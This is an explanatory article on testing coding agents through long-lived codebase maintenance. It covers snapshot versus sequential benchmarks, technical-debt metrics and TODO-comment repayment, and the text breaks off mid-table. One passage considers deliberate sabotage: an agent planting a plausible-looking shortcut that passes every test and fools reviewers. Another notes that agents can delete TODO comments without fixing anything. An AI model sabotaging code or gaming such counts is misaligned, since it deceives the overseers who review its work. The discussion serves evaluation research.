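# Long-lived codebase maintenance as a test of coding agents: reliability, technical debt and hidden sabotage

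## Software maintenance and how coding agents are tested

Software maintenance is the work of changing an existing program over time while keeping what already works. It includes fixing bugs, adding features, cleaning up code, and adapting the program to changes in its environment. As of late 2026, coding agents do a good deal of this work. A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits and runs code by itself over many steps, usually after a person describes the desired change in a few sentences. Each change the agent makes becomes the starting point for the next one, so a careless edit may cause no problems this week but many in six months. Most tests of coding agents score a single change and then discard it, so they don't measure these delayed problems. Some newer tests keep the change and have the agent build on it.

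### A small program and its upkeep

Suppose two programmers maintain the program that calculates bills for a bicycle-hire shop. They keep the code in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. Each entry in that history is a commit, a saved set of edits with a note of who made them and why. When a customer complains about a wrong bill, the manager writes an issue, a short report of the fault. One programmer edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edits into the shared version. The other programmer then does a code review, which means reading the edits and approving them, perhaps after asking for changes.

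The repository also holds a test suite, a set of small programs that run the billing code on known cases and compare the results with the correct answers. One test might check that a hire from 10:00 to 13:00 costs €12. Because people forget to run tests, many projects use continuous integration, in which a server runs the suite automatically every time someone proposes a change. Programmers then see any failure before they merge the change.

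The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), sorts maintenance by purpose. Correcting the wrong bill is corrective maintenance, and fixing a fault before any customer runs into it is preventive. Updating the billing program after the card-payment company changes its system is adaptive, and adding electric bicycles to the price list is additive. Perfective maintenance improves existing software, for example by making the code faster or easier to modify.

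Nobody seems to have good figures for how maintenance work divides up. The University at Albany's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* repeats the usual textbook shares: 50% perfective (which in this older scheme includes new functions), 25% adaptive, 21% corrective and 4% preventive. It warns that these figures come from studies in the early 1980s and probably no longer hold. If they are roughly right, a test of only bug reports covers about a fifth of maintenance work.

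### Why the work does not run out

The classic account of why programs keep changing comes from the computer scientist M. M. Lehman, who studied IBM's programming process in 1968 and then analyzed data on some 26 releases of the company's OS/360 operating system. Lehman found regularities that nobody had planned and wrote them up as laws. *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) lists eight, and two matter most here. Under the law of continuing change, programs "must be continually adapted else they become progressively less satisfactory". Under the law of increasing complexity, a program grows more complex as it evolves "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it".

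Lehman's laws apply only to what he called E-type programs. Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) explain in *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* that these programs model some part of the real world and have to change when it does. The billing program is E-type because whenever the shop changes its prices or the government changes the tax, the code will be wrong until someone edits it. A routine that sorts a list is not E-type, because its specification is fixed and the work is finished once the routine meets it.

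Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested all eight laws on 705 releases of nine open-source programs. The laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. One of them, the file-sharing program Samba, grew from 5,514 lines of code in 1993 to more than a million in 2009. The other six laws, including increasing complexity, failed for some programs or held only under some ways of measuring them, so rising complexity is better read as a tendency than as a law. The "unless" clause also makes that law hard to disprove, since a program that stayed simple may have had people who kept cleaning it up.

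That clean-up is easy to put off. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog summary of Lehman's 1980 paper of the same name, quotes his complaint that managers pursue "maximum local payoff with visible short-term benefit" and discount later penalties that they cannot predict or price. Those penalties are substantial, since estimates collected by Neamtiu and colleagues put maintenance and evolution at 50% to 90% of total software costs.

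### How a snapshot benchmark scores a patch

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The best-known one for coding agents is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It is a snapshot benchmark, meaning that the agent gets one task on one fixed version of the code and is scored only on the result.

The tasks are real pieces of past maintenance. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the ones that the projects had merged, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests. For each of these they took the code as it stood just before the human fix and ran the tests from the pull request on it. Then they applied the human fix and ran the same tests again. This gives two useful lists:

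- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix. They show whether a patch solves the problem in the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after. They show whether a patch has broken something that used to work, which programmers call a regression.

Jimenez and colleagues dropped candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the text of the issue and the old code, and returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. It never sees the tests. The patch succeeds only if every test on both lists passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix, a fix that causes a regression and the absence of a valid patch all count equally as failures.

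This rule is strict, but it covers a fairly small part of the code. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, all from the test files that the original programmer edited, while the codebases average 438,000 lines. A patch that breaks a distant part of the program can still get full marks because no tests from that part are included.

In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks, the most of any model Jimenez and colleagues tried. That figure is now out of date. OpenAI released a more reliable subset, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. In February 2026 it published a notice, cited in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), explaining why even that subset no longer measures what the best models can do. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, describes some of the benchmark's many successors, including versions with other programming languages,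 with images, and with longer and harder tasks.

### Two fixes with the same score

The bicycle shop can also illustrate a separate weakness, which harder tasks do not fix. Customers must return a bicycle in less than 24 hours. The billing code receives the full date and time of the start and end of each hire, but it uses only the hours. For a hire from 22:00 on Friday to 02:00 on Saturday, it subtracts 22 from 2, gets minus 20 hours, and bills the customer minus €80, so someone opens an issue.

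One agent adds a line that adds 24 to the number of hours if it comes out negative. Another agent rewrites the calculation so that it subtracts the full dates and times. Both versions now bill the correct €16. As long as the 24-hour rule stands, both charge the right amount for every hire the shop allows, so no fair test of the billing could tell them apart.

Then the shop decides to offer weekend hires, and the next issue asks for the limit to go.

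| Hire | Role in the tests | Correct bill | Original code | "Add 24" fix | Full-date fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 10:00 to 13:00 | Pass-to-pass, first task | €12 | €12 | €12 | €12 |
| Friday 22:00 to Saturday 02:00 | Fail-to-pass, first task | €16 | −€80 | €16 | €16 |
| Friday 10:00 to Sunday 12:00 | Fail-to-pass, second task | €200 | €8 | €8 | €200 |

If the program already has the full-date fix, the agent can complete the second task by deleting the 24-hour rule. With the other fix, deleting the rule leaves a program that charges €8 for 50 hours. The agent then has to notice the error, work out its cause, and undo the earlier shortcut. If the same shortcut has since been copied into the shop's monthly accounts, the agent has to find that copy too.

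A snapshot benchmark can include both tasks and still never show the difference. Between SWE-bench tasks in the same repository, Jimenez and colleagues' software wipes the agent's edits and loads the version that the human programmers had at that point, so the shortcut disappears before it can do any harm. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of snapshot testing in general. They argue that a brittle fix can pass the same tests as clean, extensible code, and that the difference shows only when the code has to change again.

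### Carrying the changes forward

The obvious remedy is a sequential benchmark, in which the agent's edits stay in the code and its later tasks start from them.

Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the requests in order, and let $h_i$ be the code as the human programmers left it after request $i$. In a snapshot benchmark, the agent always applies $r_i$ to $h_{i-1}$. In a sequential benchmark, it applies $r_i$ to $a_{i-1}$, the code it produced on the previous task, and the result is $a_i$. The first task is the same in both because $a_0 = h_0$. By the tenth task of a sequential benchmark, the agent is working on code that contains its changes from the first nine.

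A test can be long without being sequential. Some benchmarks combine all the changes between two releases of a program into one large task, and others have the agent write a whole repository from scratch. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, group these with the snapshot tests because each task begins on a reset codebase. They report that scores fell from above 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% once agents had to build on their own work. The drop is large enough to suggest that the two kinds of test measure different things, though its size is a poor guide to current agents because the models compared are no longer the newest.

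Sequential testing makes agents' scores harder to compare, because after the first task no two agents are working on the same code. A failure on one task may also result from something the agent did on an earlier one.

### How much of the work agents now do

In late 2026 coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anthropic says its Claude models write more than 80% of the new production code it merges (Ghosh, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Google's engineers still approve that code.

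EconoTimes also reports a wider survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. This figure includes code that AI only helped write, covers an earlier year and relies on respondents' own estimates, so it isn't directly comparable with the company figures.

The volume of code matters as much as the share. Richmond (2026) reports in *Anthropic Technical Expert* that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times more code per quarter, and that Fiona Fung, who manages the company's Claude Code and Cowork teams, considers coding "no longer the bottleneck". If she is right, checking code is a likely new bottleneck. Code review worked in the bicycle shop because one person wrote a few lines and another had time to read them.

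This raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether agents maintain software reliably, so that the program still works and is still easy to change after the fiftieth request. Researchers can test this by running long sequences of tasks and counting what breaks.

The other question is whether anyone would notice sabotage, meaning that an agent did the work badly on purpose. Counting failures helps much less here. The "add 24" line could come from an agent that did not think about weekends, or from one that foresaw the weekend hires and set out to make the shop lose money on them. In both cases the patch would be identical, every test would pass, and the reviewer would see a plausible fix for the fault that the customer reported. A good reliability record does not rule out sabotage either, because an agent that can maintain a large program well also has the skill to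 choose where a mistake will do damage and look innocent.

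## Technical debt and how it is measured in agent-written code

The "add 24" fix from the bicycle shop is a small example of technical debt, the extra future work that results from meeting an immediate need with a poor change. The programmer Ward Cunningham came up with the metaphor in 1992, in a short report on WyCash, an investment management program. A team that ships imperfect code gets something useful sooner but has more work later, just as a borrower gets money sooner and repays it with interest. The principal is the work of fixing the code, and the interest is the extra effort each later change takes until then.

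Suppose rewriting the shop's calculation with full dates would take an hour, and the shortcut adds 20 minutes to each change to the billing. After three changes, the interest equals the hour the rewrite would have taken, and the shortcut is still there. If nobody changes the billing again, the interest is zero and the shortcut was worthwhile. The size of a debt therefore depends on what happens to the program later, which makes it hard to measure from the current code alone.

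Not everything that annoys a programmer is technical debt. The bill for minus €80 was a bug, because the program was already producing a wrong result. The "add 24" line is debt, because it produces correct bills but makes later work harder. An unfamiliar style slows a reader down for only a week or so, whereas debt keeps slowing the work. Postponing work can also be sensible. Leaving out group discounts creates no debt if nobody has asked for them and they will be no harder to add next year.

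Developers admit to some of their debt in TODO comments, but most studies of agents look for it in the code itself.

### Measures taken from the code

The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It is the number of independent paths through a function, and for ordinary code it equals one plus the number of points where the program has to choose. Here is a possible billing function for the bicycle shop:

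```python
def bill(hours, electric, member):
    if hours <= 0:
        raise ValueError("hire must end after it starts")
    rate = 6 if electric else 4
    price = hours * rate
    if member and hours > 3:
        price = price * 0.9
    return price
```

The first `if`, the rate, and the second `if` are each a choice. The `and` is a fourth, because the program checks the number of hours only for members. Four choices plus one makes a complexity of 5. McCabe's general formula, $E - N + 2$, gives the same answer from a flowchart with $E$ arrows and $N$ boxes. With a box for each test and each action, and one for the end, this function's flowchart has 14 arrows and 11 boxes.

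Cyclomatic complexity only partly captures the difference between the shop's two fixes. The "add 24" fix needs an `if`, which raises the complexity by one, and the full-date fix doesn't. But a Python programmer could write the same shortcut without an `if` as `hours % 24`, the remainder after division by 24, which turns minus 20 into 4. This version would carry the same debt without raising the complexity.

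The maintainability index rolls several measures into one score, with higher meaning better. A common version is

$$\text{MI} = 171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,C - 16.2\ln L$$

where $C$ is cyclomatic complexity, $L$ is the number of lines, and $V$ is a count of the symbols in the code, weighted by how many different ones there are. Length matters far more than the name suggests. Doubling the number of lines takes off about 11 points through $L$ alone, as much as 49 extra branches would.

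Duplication is simpler to measure, as the share of lines that repeat other lines. The minimum length of a repeat varies by tool. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used SonarQube, which usually ignores repeats shorter than ten statements or 100 symbols. The remaining common measure is the number of warnings from a linter, a program that checks code against a list of rules without running it and reports problems such as overlong lines or unused variables.

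### Watching the numbers move: SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how code quality changes as agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems, split into a total of 196 checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each checkpoint it receives a new description of what the program should do, plus its own earlier code, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The description covers only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and then build on it at later checkpoints.

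In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote every function to handle only Python has to rewrite a lot at the second checkpoint, and more at the fifth.

Orlanski and colleagues track two measures of their own. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They first give each function $f$ a mass, using its cyclomatic complexity $CC$ and its number of source lines $SLOC$:

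$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total function mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have two small functions, one with complexity 4 and 9 lines and one with complexity 5 and 16 lines, and a large function with complexity 12 and 64 lines. Their masses are 12, 20 and 96, so erosion is 96/128, or 0.75. If the agent split the large function into two functions, each with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion would drop to zero.

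Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The researchers drew some of these patterns from agent-written code and from complaints on social media, so the measure probably detects agents' bad habits better than people's.

None of the 15 models in the paper got through a whole problem without failing a test. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). This scoring is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. When only each checkpoint's new tests are counted, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

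Meanwhile the code got worse by both measures. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity from 13 to 92, partly because the agent wrote a separate, near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options.

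Orlanski and colleagues compared agent code with 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each project's history. Agent code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded. Of the human projects with enough history, 68% ended up more verbose than they began, not far below the agents' 75.5%. Agents added 1.4 percentage points of verbosity per checkpoint, compared with 0.2 per sampled commit in human projects. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while many of the human commits come from programs so large that one feature barely changes the average. The difference in overall verbosity and erosion is harder to dismiss. Hobby projects with almost no following were about as eroded as famous ones, so the selection of well-kept projects can't fully explain the difference.

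Telling the agent to write better code helps at the start. With a prompt that warned against needless checks, trivial wrappers and giant functions, average erosion fell by 34% to 58% on three GPT models, and GPT 5.5's erosion fell below the human average. GPT 5.5's code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, and it passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. Only GPT 5.4's code improved over the course of a problem under this prompt. Asking for a written plan first also made the code cleaner but did not stop the decline.

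Newer models appear on *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark. The first four rows of the table come from the paper and the rest from the leaderboard.

| Code | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |
| Agents in the paper, average | – | 0.68 | 0.44 | – |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
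| GPT 5.5, quality prompt | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

The best score has gone up by three checkpoints, which is surprisingly little given how fast agents have improved on other tests. Verbosity has fallen a lot. GPT 6 Astra at its highest setting is even below the human average, though the comparison is loose because the leaderboard lists 341 patterns and the paper had 137. Erosion has not fallen in the same way, and every newer model in the table is well above the human figure. These are averages over whole problems, so they don't show whether the newer models'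 code still gets worse as it grows.

### Code that works but is badly built

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, took a more direct approach than counting branches. They wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a tempting shortcut and a better-structured alternative. Each project has two sets of hidden checks: functional tests of whether the new feature works, and structural checks for signs that the agent took the shortcut. In one project, the agent has to let users type filters such as "status=open" on one line. The project already has code that validates filters, and the structural check looks for a second validator written by the agent.

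The 23 combinations of model and setup passed an average of 36.2% of projects on both counts, and the best passed 57.1%. The pass rate was lowest, at 4.3%, where agents had to keep parts of the program from depending on each other. It was also much lower on projects with several successive changes (20.6%) than on those with a single change (53.5%).

In 64 of 483 attempts, the code passed every functional test but failed the structural check. Zhu and colleagues report this as 13.3% of all attempts, but the share of working attempts is more telling. Of the 239 or so attempts that worked, more than a quarter had the flaw that the project was meant to expose.

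Code can fail the structural check without having a serious flaw. In the paper's lead example, the agent extends an `add` function to new types of number, and in 17 of 23 setups it wrote a separate one-line version for each type instead of one general version. This fails the check, but the result is four lines of easily readable code, and supporting a fifth type would take one more line. If this is technical debt, it adds very little maintenance work.

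The gap between working code and good code also appears in larger tasks, and it affects which model ranks first. Senior SWE-Bench scores agents once on whether their solution works and again on whether it is also well designed. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 led on the basic score, with 56.8% to Claude Fable 5's 46.5%. When solutions also had to be well designed, Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9%.

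SWE-CI, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, draws its tasks from the real histories of Python projects, so agents' code can be compared with human code for the same job. On tasks that the agents solved, 15 of 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, a popular linter, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index. The agents also changed fewer lines than the people had. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have learned surface conventions better than structure, and that people wrote the extra lines to keep the code maintainable.

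That may be right, but the prompt limited the agents to necessary changes and barred them from expanding the scope on their own, which more or less rules out tidying up. The people who wrote the reference code had no such rule. The prompt may also explain why the agents' code looks terse here and wordy in SlopCodeBench, where they start with an empty folder.

### Debt in real projects

He et al. matched 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups changed over the same months. For example, if warnings rose by 50% among adopters and by 15% among the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of about 30% (1.50/1.15).

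Warnings rose by 30.3% and complexity by 41.6%, and both stayed up, while duplication showed no clear change. The gain in speed was brief, as commits were up by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that.

Much of the rise in warnings seems to come from the projects having more code. In a second model that accounted more fully for each project's growth, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings. Its effect on complexity remained but shrank to 9%, which is the better estimate of how much more complex the code was for its size.

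The same model links complexity to slower work later. He and colleagues write that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, but this looks like an error. Their coefficient is −0.718, and if both quantities are on logarithmic scales, as they seem to be, doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by $2^{-0.718}$, or 0.61, which is a drop of 39%. That is still a large drop, but lines added is a crude measure of progress, and the projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

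*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of agents' own commits, covers 302,600 commits that carry the signature of an AI coding tool, from 6,299 public projects. The researchers ran linters and a security scanner on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether each new problem was still there in the latest version. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. The commits introduced 484,366 problems in total, and 22.7% of those the researchers could track were still present. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that 86% were real.

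Some of the problems counted as technical debt in the headline are plainly bugs. In one case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the program crashed. The problems closest to debt are code smells, which are signs of poor construction such as an error handler that silently ignores every error. Code smells make up 89.3% of the total, and the agents removed slightly more of them (439,817) than they added (432,748). The agents did net harm on correctness and security, introducing about one and a half security problems for each one they fixed.

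The survival rate was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If developers were fixing problems steadily, fewer of the older ones should remain, so it looks as though they fix most problems early or not at all. Liu and colleagues have no comparison group of human commits, so we can't tell from their data whether people would have left less debt behind.

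### From worse numbers to higher costs

The conclusion that agent-written code will take more work to maintain depends on several inferences beyond these numbers, and some of them are weak.

To show that agents create more technical debt than people, their code would have to be worse than what people would have written for the same job. Agents look worse on erosion and on the maintainability index, but not on Pylint's rules, and in the field they removed as many code smells as they added. The comparisons are also uneven, because none of these studies had people write the SlopCodeBench programs, and SWE-CI held agents to a rule that its human programmers didn't have to follow.

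The measures would also have to track how hard code is to change, but they are proxies developed with human readers in mind. The weights in the maintainability index, for example, were fitted to Hewlett-Packard engineers' ratings of their own systems. Such a formula can work on average and still fail badly in particular cases. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the average for agents in the SlopCodeBench paper, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. Such repetition can be deliberate, since it lets a developer change one model without breaking the others. The metrics also leave out many kinds of debt. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which surveyed 137 software professionals, covers ten dimensions of debt, and linters don't help with most of the bigger ones, such as a poor overall architecture.

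If agents do most of the maintenance, a measure built around human readers may be irrelevant. He and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether complexity metrics suit AI-generated code that looks convoluted but is easy for a machine to check. An appendix to the SlopCodeBench paper includes a rough test of this. The correlation between a program's erosion and the agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, which is practically zero. The correlation between erosion and the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.167. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502, though long programs tend to be the ones at later checkpoints, where the work may be harder anyway. A cleaner test would give agents the same task on different versions of the code and count how often they fail.

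Interest on technical debt also comes due only when someone returns to the code, and it stops when someone replaces that code. Agents have made replacement easier. Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026) describes an experiment at HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for working with coding agents. For three or four months, the company let agents build a system with little supervision and left questionable code in place to see whether they could recover. They ended up with 30,000 to 40,000 lines that the company decided to abandon. This is one case, and Horthy, the company's founder, has a product to sell, but it shows that debt can lead to abandoned code as well as slower work. Abandoning code becomes a smaller loss as agents get better at rebuilding it.

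## TODO comments and whether removing them repays debt

Whoever wrote the "add 24" fix for the bicycle shop may have known that it was a shortcut. A careful programmer would have left a note beside it:

```python
# TODO: wrong for hires over 24 hours, use the full dates
if hours < 0:
    hours = hours + 24
```

Python ignores everything after the `#`, so the note, or comment, is only for people and agents reading the code. Researchers call debt that developers acknowledge in a comment self-admitted technical debt, or SATD. Developers usually mark it with TODO, FIXME or HACK, though some admit a shortcut without using any of these markers.

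TODO comments are attractive to designers of maintenance tests. Complexity scores and linter warnings only suggest that code may be hard to change, whereas a TODO comment comes from someone who knew the program, marked the spot and often explained what to do about it. A designer can find hundreds of tasks with a text search, give them to an agent, and count how many comments are gone at the end. But an agent can also delete a comment without changing the code. Human developers do this too, and research on them shows how misleading a simple count can be.

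### How much of it developers remove

Potdar and Shihab ran the first study of such comments in 2014, on four large open-source projects that included Eclipse and Chromium OS. Between 26.3% and 63.5% of those comments eventually disappeared, depending on the project, according to *FIXME* (Muse, Nagy and colleagues, 2022). Bavota and Russo then repeated the study on 159 projects, where the comments survived more than 1,000 commits on average. Their number grew over time because developers kept adding new ones that they never fixed.

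The survival times that later papers quote come from a 2017 study of five Java projects. Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, found that developers removed most of the comments, usually their own. The median comment lasted about 18 to 172 days, depending on the project. Muse and colleagues mistakenly give these figures as averages. The averages were much longer, at 82 to 613 days, presumably because a few comments stayed for years.

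Removal rates seem to be lower in scientific software. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (Melin, Eisty and colleagues, 2026) followed nearly 19,000 comments in nine research programs and found that developers had removed only 37.8% of them on average. Developers removed a smaller share in projects with more code per contributor, which suggests that they had too much to maintain, though nine projects are too few to confirm this.

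| Study | Projects | Comments removed | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potdar and Shihab | 4 | 26.3% to 63.5% | – |
| Bavota and Russo | 159 | about 57% | over 1,000 commits on average |
| Maldonado and colleagues | 5 | 40.5% to 90.6% | project medians of 18 to 172 days |
| Melin and colleagues | 9 | 15.0% to 58.6% | project medians of 112 to 497 days |

(For Potdar and Shihab's study, Melin and colleagues give a higher range, 39.9% to 74.6%.)

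The survival times are underestimates, because Melin and colleagues could time only the comments that developers had removed. A comment still in the code after 12 years isn't included in the median. Since more than 60% of the comments in the scientific programs were still there, the typical comment must last much longer than the times in the table.

The removal rates also depend on the software used to identify debt comments, which can have a high error rate. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, checked 377 flagged comments by hand and found that 166 (44%) were false alarms. Yoshimoto, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?*, used a different detector and found only 10 false alarms among 129 comments (8%).

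### What happened to the code

None of these rates shows whether anybody fixed anything. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, went back to the same five Java projects to find out. They started with 1,983 comments that belonged to a particular method (Java's word for a function) and had apparently disappeared. In 292 of these cases the comment had only moved, changed its wording, or ended up in a renamed file. For the other 1,691, they compared the code just before and just after the comment vanished. These are the totals for the five projects:

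| What developers did | Removals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the whole class, a group of related methods | 500 | 30% |
| Deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| Deleted the comment and left the method unchanged | 176 | 10% |
| Changed the method | 779 | 46% |

Forty-four percent of the comments disappeared because the code around them was removed. Zampetti and colleagues summarize these "accidental" removals as 20% to 50%, a range that later papers repeat, but their own counts for each project run from 26% in Apache Camel to 60% in Log4j and Tomcat.

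Treating the 46% as repaid debt and the rest as false oversimplifies the removals. One Camel comment suggested removing some lookup methods, and a developer later made the repair by deleting them. In Tomcat, a developer deleted a comment about asynchronous processing without touching the method, under the message "Remove completed TODOs". An earlier commit seems to have done the work. In Gerrit, a developer removed a TODO about finding a better way of sorting after deciding that the existing order was reasonable.

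A changed method doesn't prove that anyone dealt with the problem in the comment, either. Zampetti and colleagues examined 148 removals in which developers had also changed an `if`, a loop or a similar statement, and found that only 106 of those changes were related to the comment. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal and Refactoring Actions*, Iammarino, Zampetti and colleagues (2019) also report that refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, often happens in the same commit as a removal but is mostly separate tidying. Commit messages rarely show whether the problem was dealt with, since they mentioned only about 8% of removals.

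The only reliable way to tell whether removing a comment repaid debt is to read the change. *Wait For It* (Maipradit, Treude and colleagues, 2019) did this for 335 removals, drawn at random from the 2,599 listed in data released by Maldonado's team. (Muse and colleagues give a total of 5,733, which may be a count of all the comments.) In 49 cases the comment was still there in an edited form or had never admitted any debt. Of the remaining 286 removals, 120 fixed the problem and 166 (58%) did not.

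These numbers allow a rough estimate, which none of the papers gives, of how many comments led to a real repair. After Zampetti and colleagues took out duplicates, the five projects had 3,727 comments, and developers had removed 2,243 (60%) of them. If 120 in every 335 removals were real repairs, about 22% of all the comments led to one. By this estimate, a benchmark that counted every missing comment as a repair would have reported nearly three times as many repairs as the developers made.

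### Comments that need a different response

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments*, call a TODO comment obsolete if it remains in the code after its task is complete. In Google's ClusterFuzz project, a TODO comment was a reminder to remove a parameter once a refactoring was finished. Developers removed the parameter but left the comment in place for more than a year. A newcomer who reads such a comment may try to do the task again and break something.

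Gao and colleagues trained a model called TDCleaner to detect obsolete TODO comments. It takes a TODO comment, a nearby code change and the commit message, and estimates whether the change completed the task. The researchers reported 18 suspected obsolete comments to their projects, and developers confirmed and removed nine. An agent is right to delete an obsolete comment, but doing so repays no debt because the task was already done.

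Other comments should stay for now. Maipradit and colleagues describe "on-hold" debt, where the developer is waiting for something to happen elsewhere. In one case, Camel's developers copied code from the Spring framework and noted that they could delete the copy if Spring fixed a certain bug. An agent has to check whether Spring has fixed the bug and, if it hasn't, should leave both the copy and the comment alone.

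There are also TODO comments that nobody could act on with confidence. In *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) read 2,863 TODOs from popular Java projects and judged 46.7% to be low quality, meaning ambiguous, lacking information or of no use to developers. In Maipradit and colleagues' sample, 15% were questions, such as why the code measured time in nanoseconds rather than milliseconds. The best response to such a comment may be to answer it or ask the maintainers.

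Many TODOs aren't debt in the strict sense. In Maipradit and colleagues' sample, the largest group (44%) consisted of requests for missing functionality, which need not be debt, as with the shop's group discounts. Only 17% were requests for refactoring. A benchmark built from unselected TODOs will therefore test building small features at least as much as repairing poor code.

### Automated repayment

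Mastropaolo, Di Penta and Bavota (2023) made the first serious attempt to have a model repair this debt, in *Towards Automatically Addressing Self-Admitted Technical Debt*. They collected 5,039 debt removals from 595 open-source projects and used them to train CodeT5, a small language model for code. The model received a comment and the code it referred to, and had to write the repaired code. The best variant succeeded on 2.30% of test cases with one attempt and 8.10% with ten. ChatGPT, without special training, succeeded on 1.19%.

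When Mastropaolo and colleagues also ran the test without the comments, the models repaired less. This makes sense, since the comment often contains part of the solution. Carrying out the instruction "Use the full dates" is much easier than finding out that something is wrong with the shop's billing. Researchers working on the repair tool DLRepay examined this link more closely in *Towards automating self-admitted technical debt repayment* (2024). Sridharan, Robredo and colleagues reported in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) that the comments were most useful when they clearly described the change.

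*Understanding the Effectiveness of LLMs in Automated Self-Admitted Technical Debt Repayment* (Sheikhaei, Tian and colleagues, January 2025) tested newer and larger models. In 2026, Melin and colleagues still wrote that automated approaches resolve only a small fraction of self-admitted debt. That may fairly summarize the published experiments, but it is a poor guide to current agents. CodeT5 was given one piece of code and wrote one answer at a time, whereas an agent can search the whole repository, run the tests, and try again when they fail. Agents that can finish a day's worth of skilled work would surely repair far more than 8% of clearly worded TODOs. Nobody seems to have published that figure, though, and measuring it will require a better metric than the number of comments removed.

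### A scoring rule for TODO tasks

Suppose a test begins with 100 TODO comments, of which 15 are obsolete and 85 mark real debt. Agent A removes 60 comments and a more cautious Agent B removes 45.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the debt and removed the comment | 25 | 32 |
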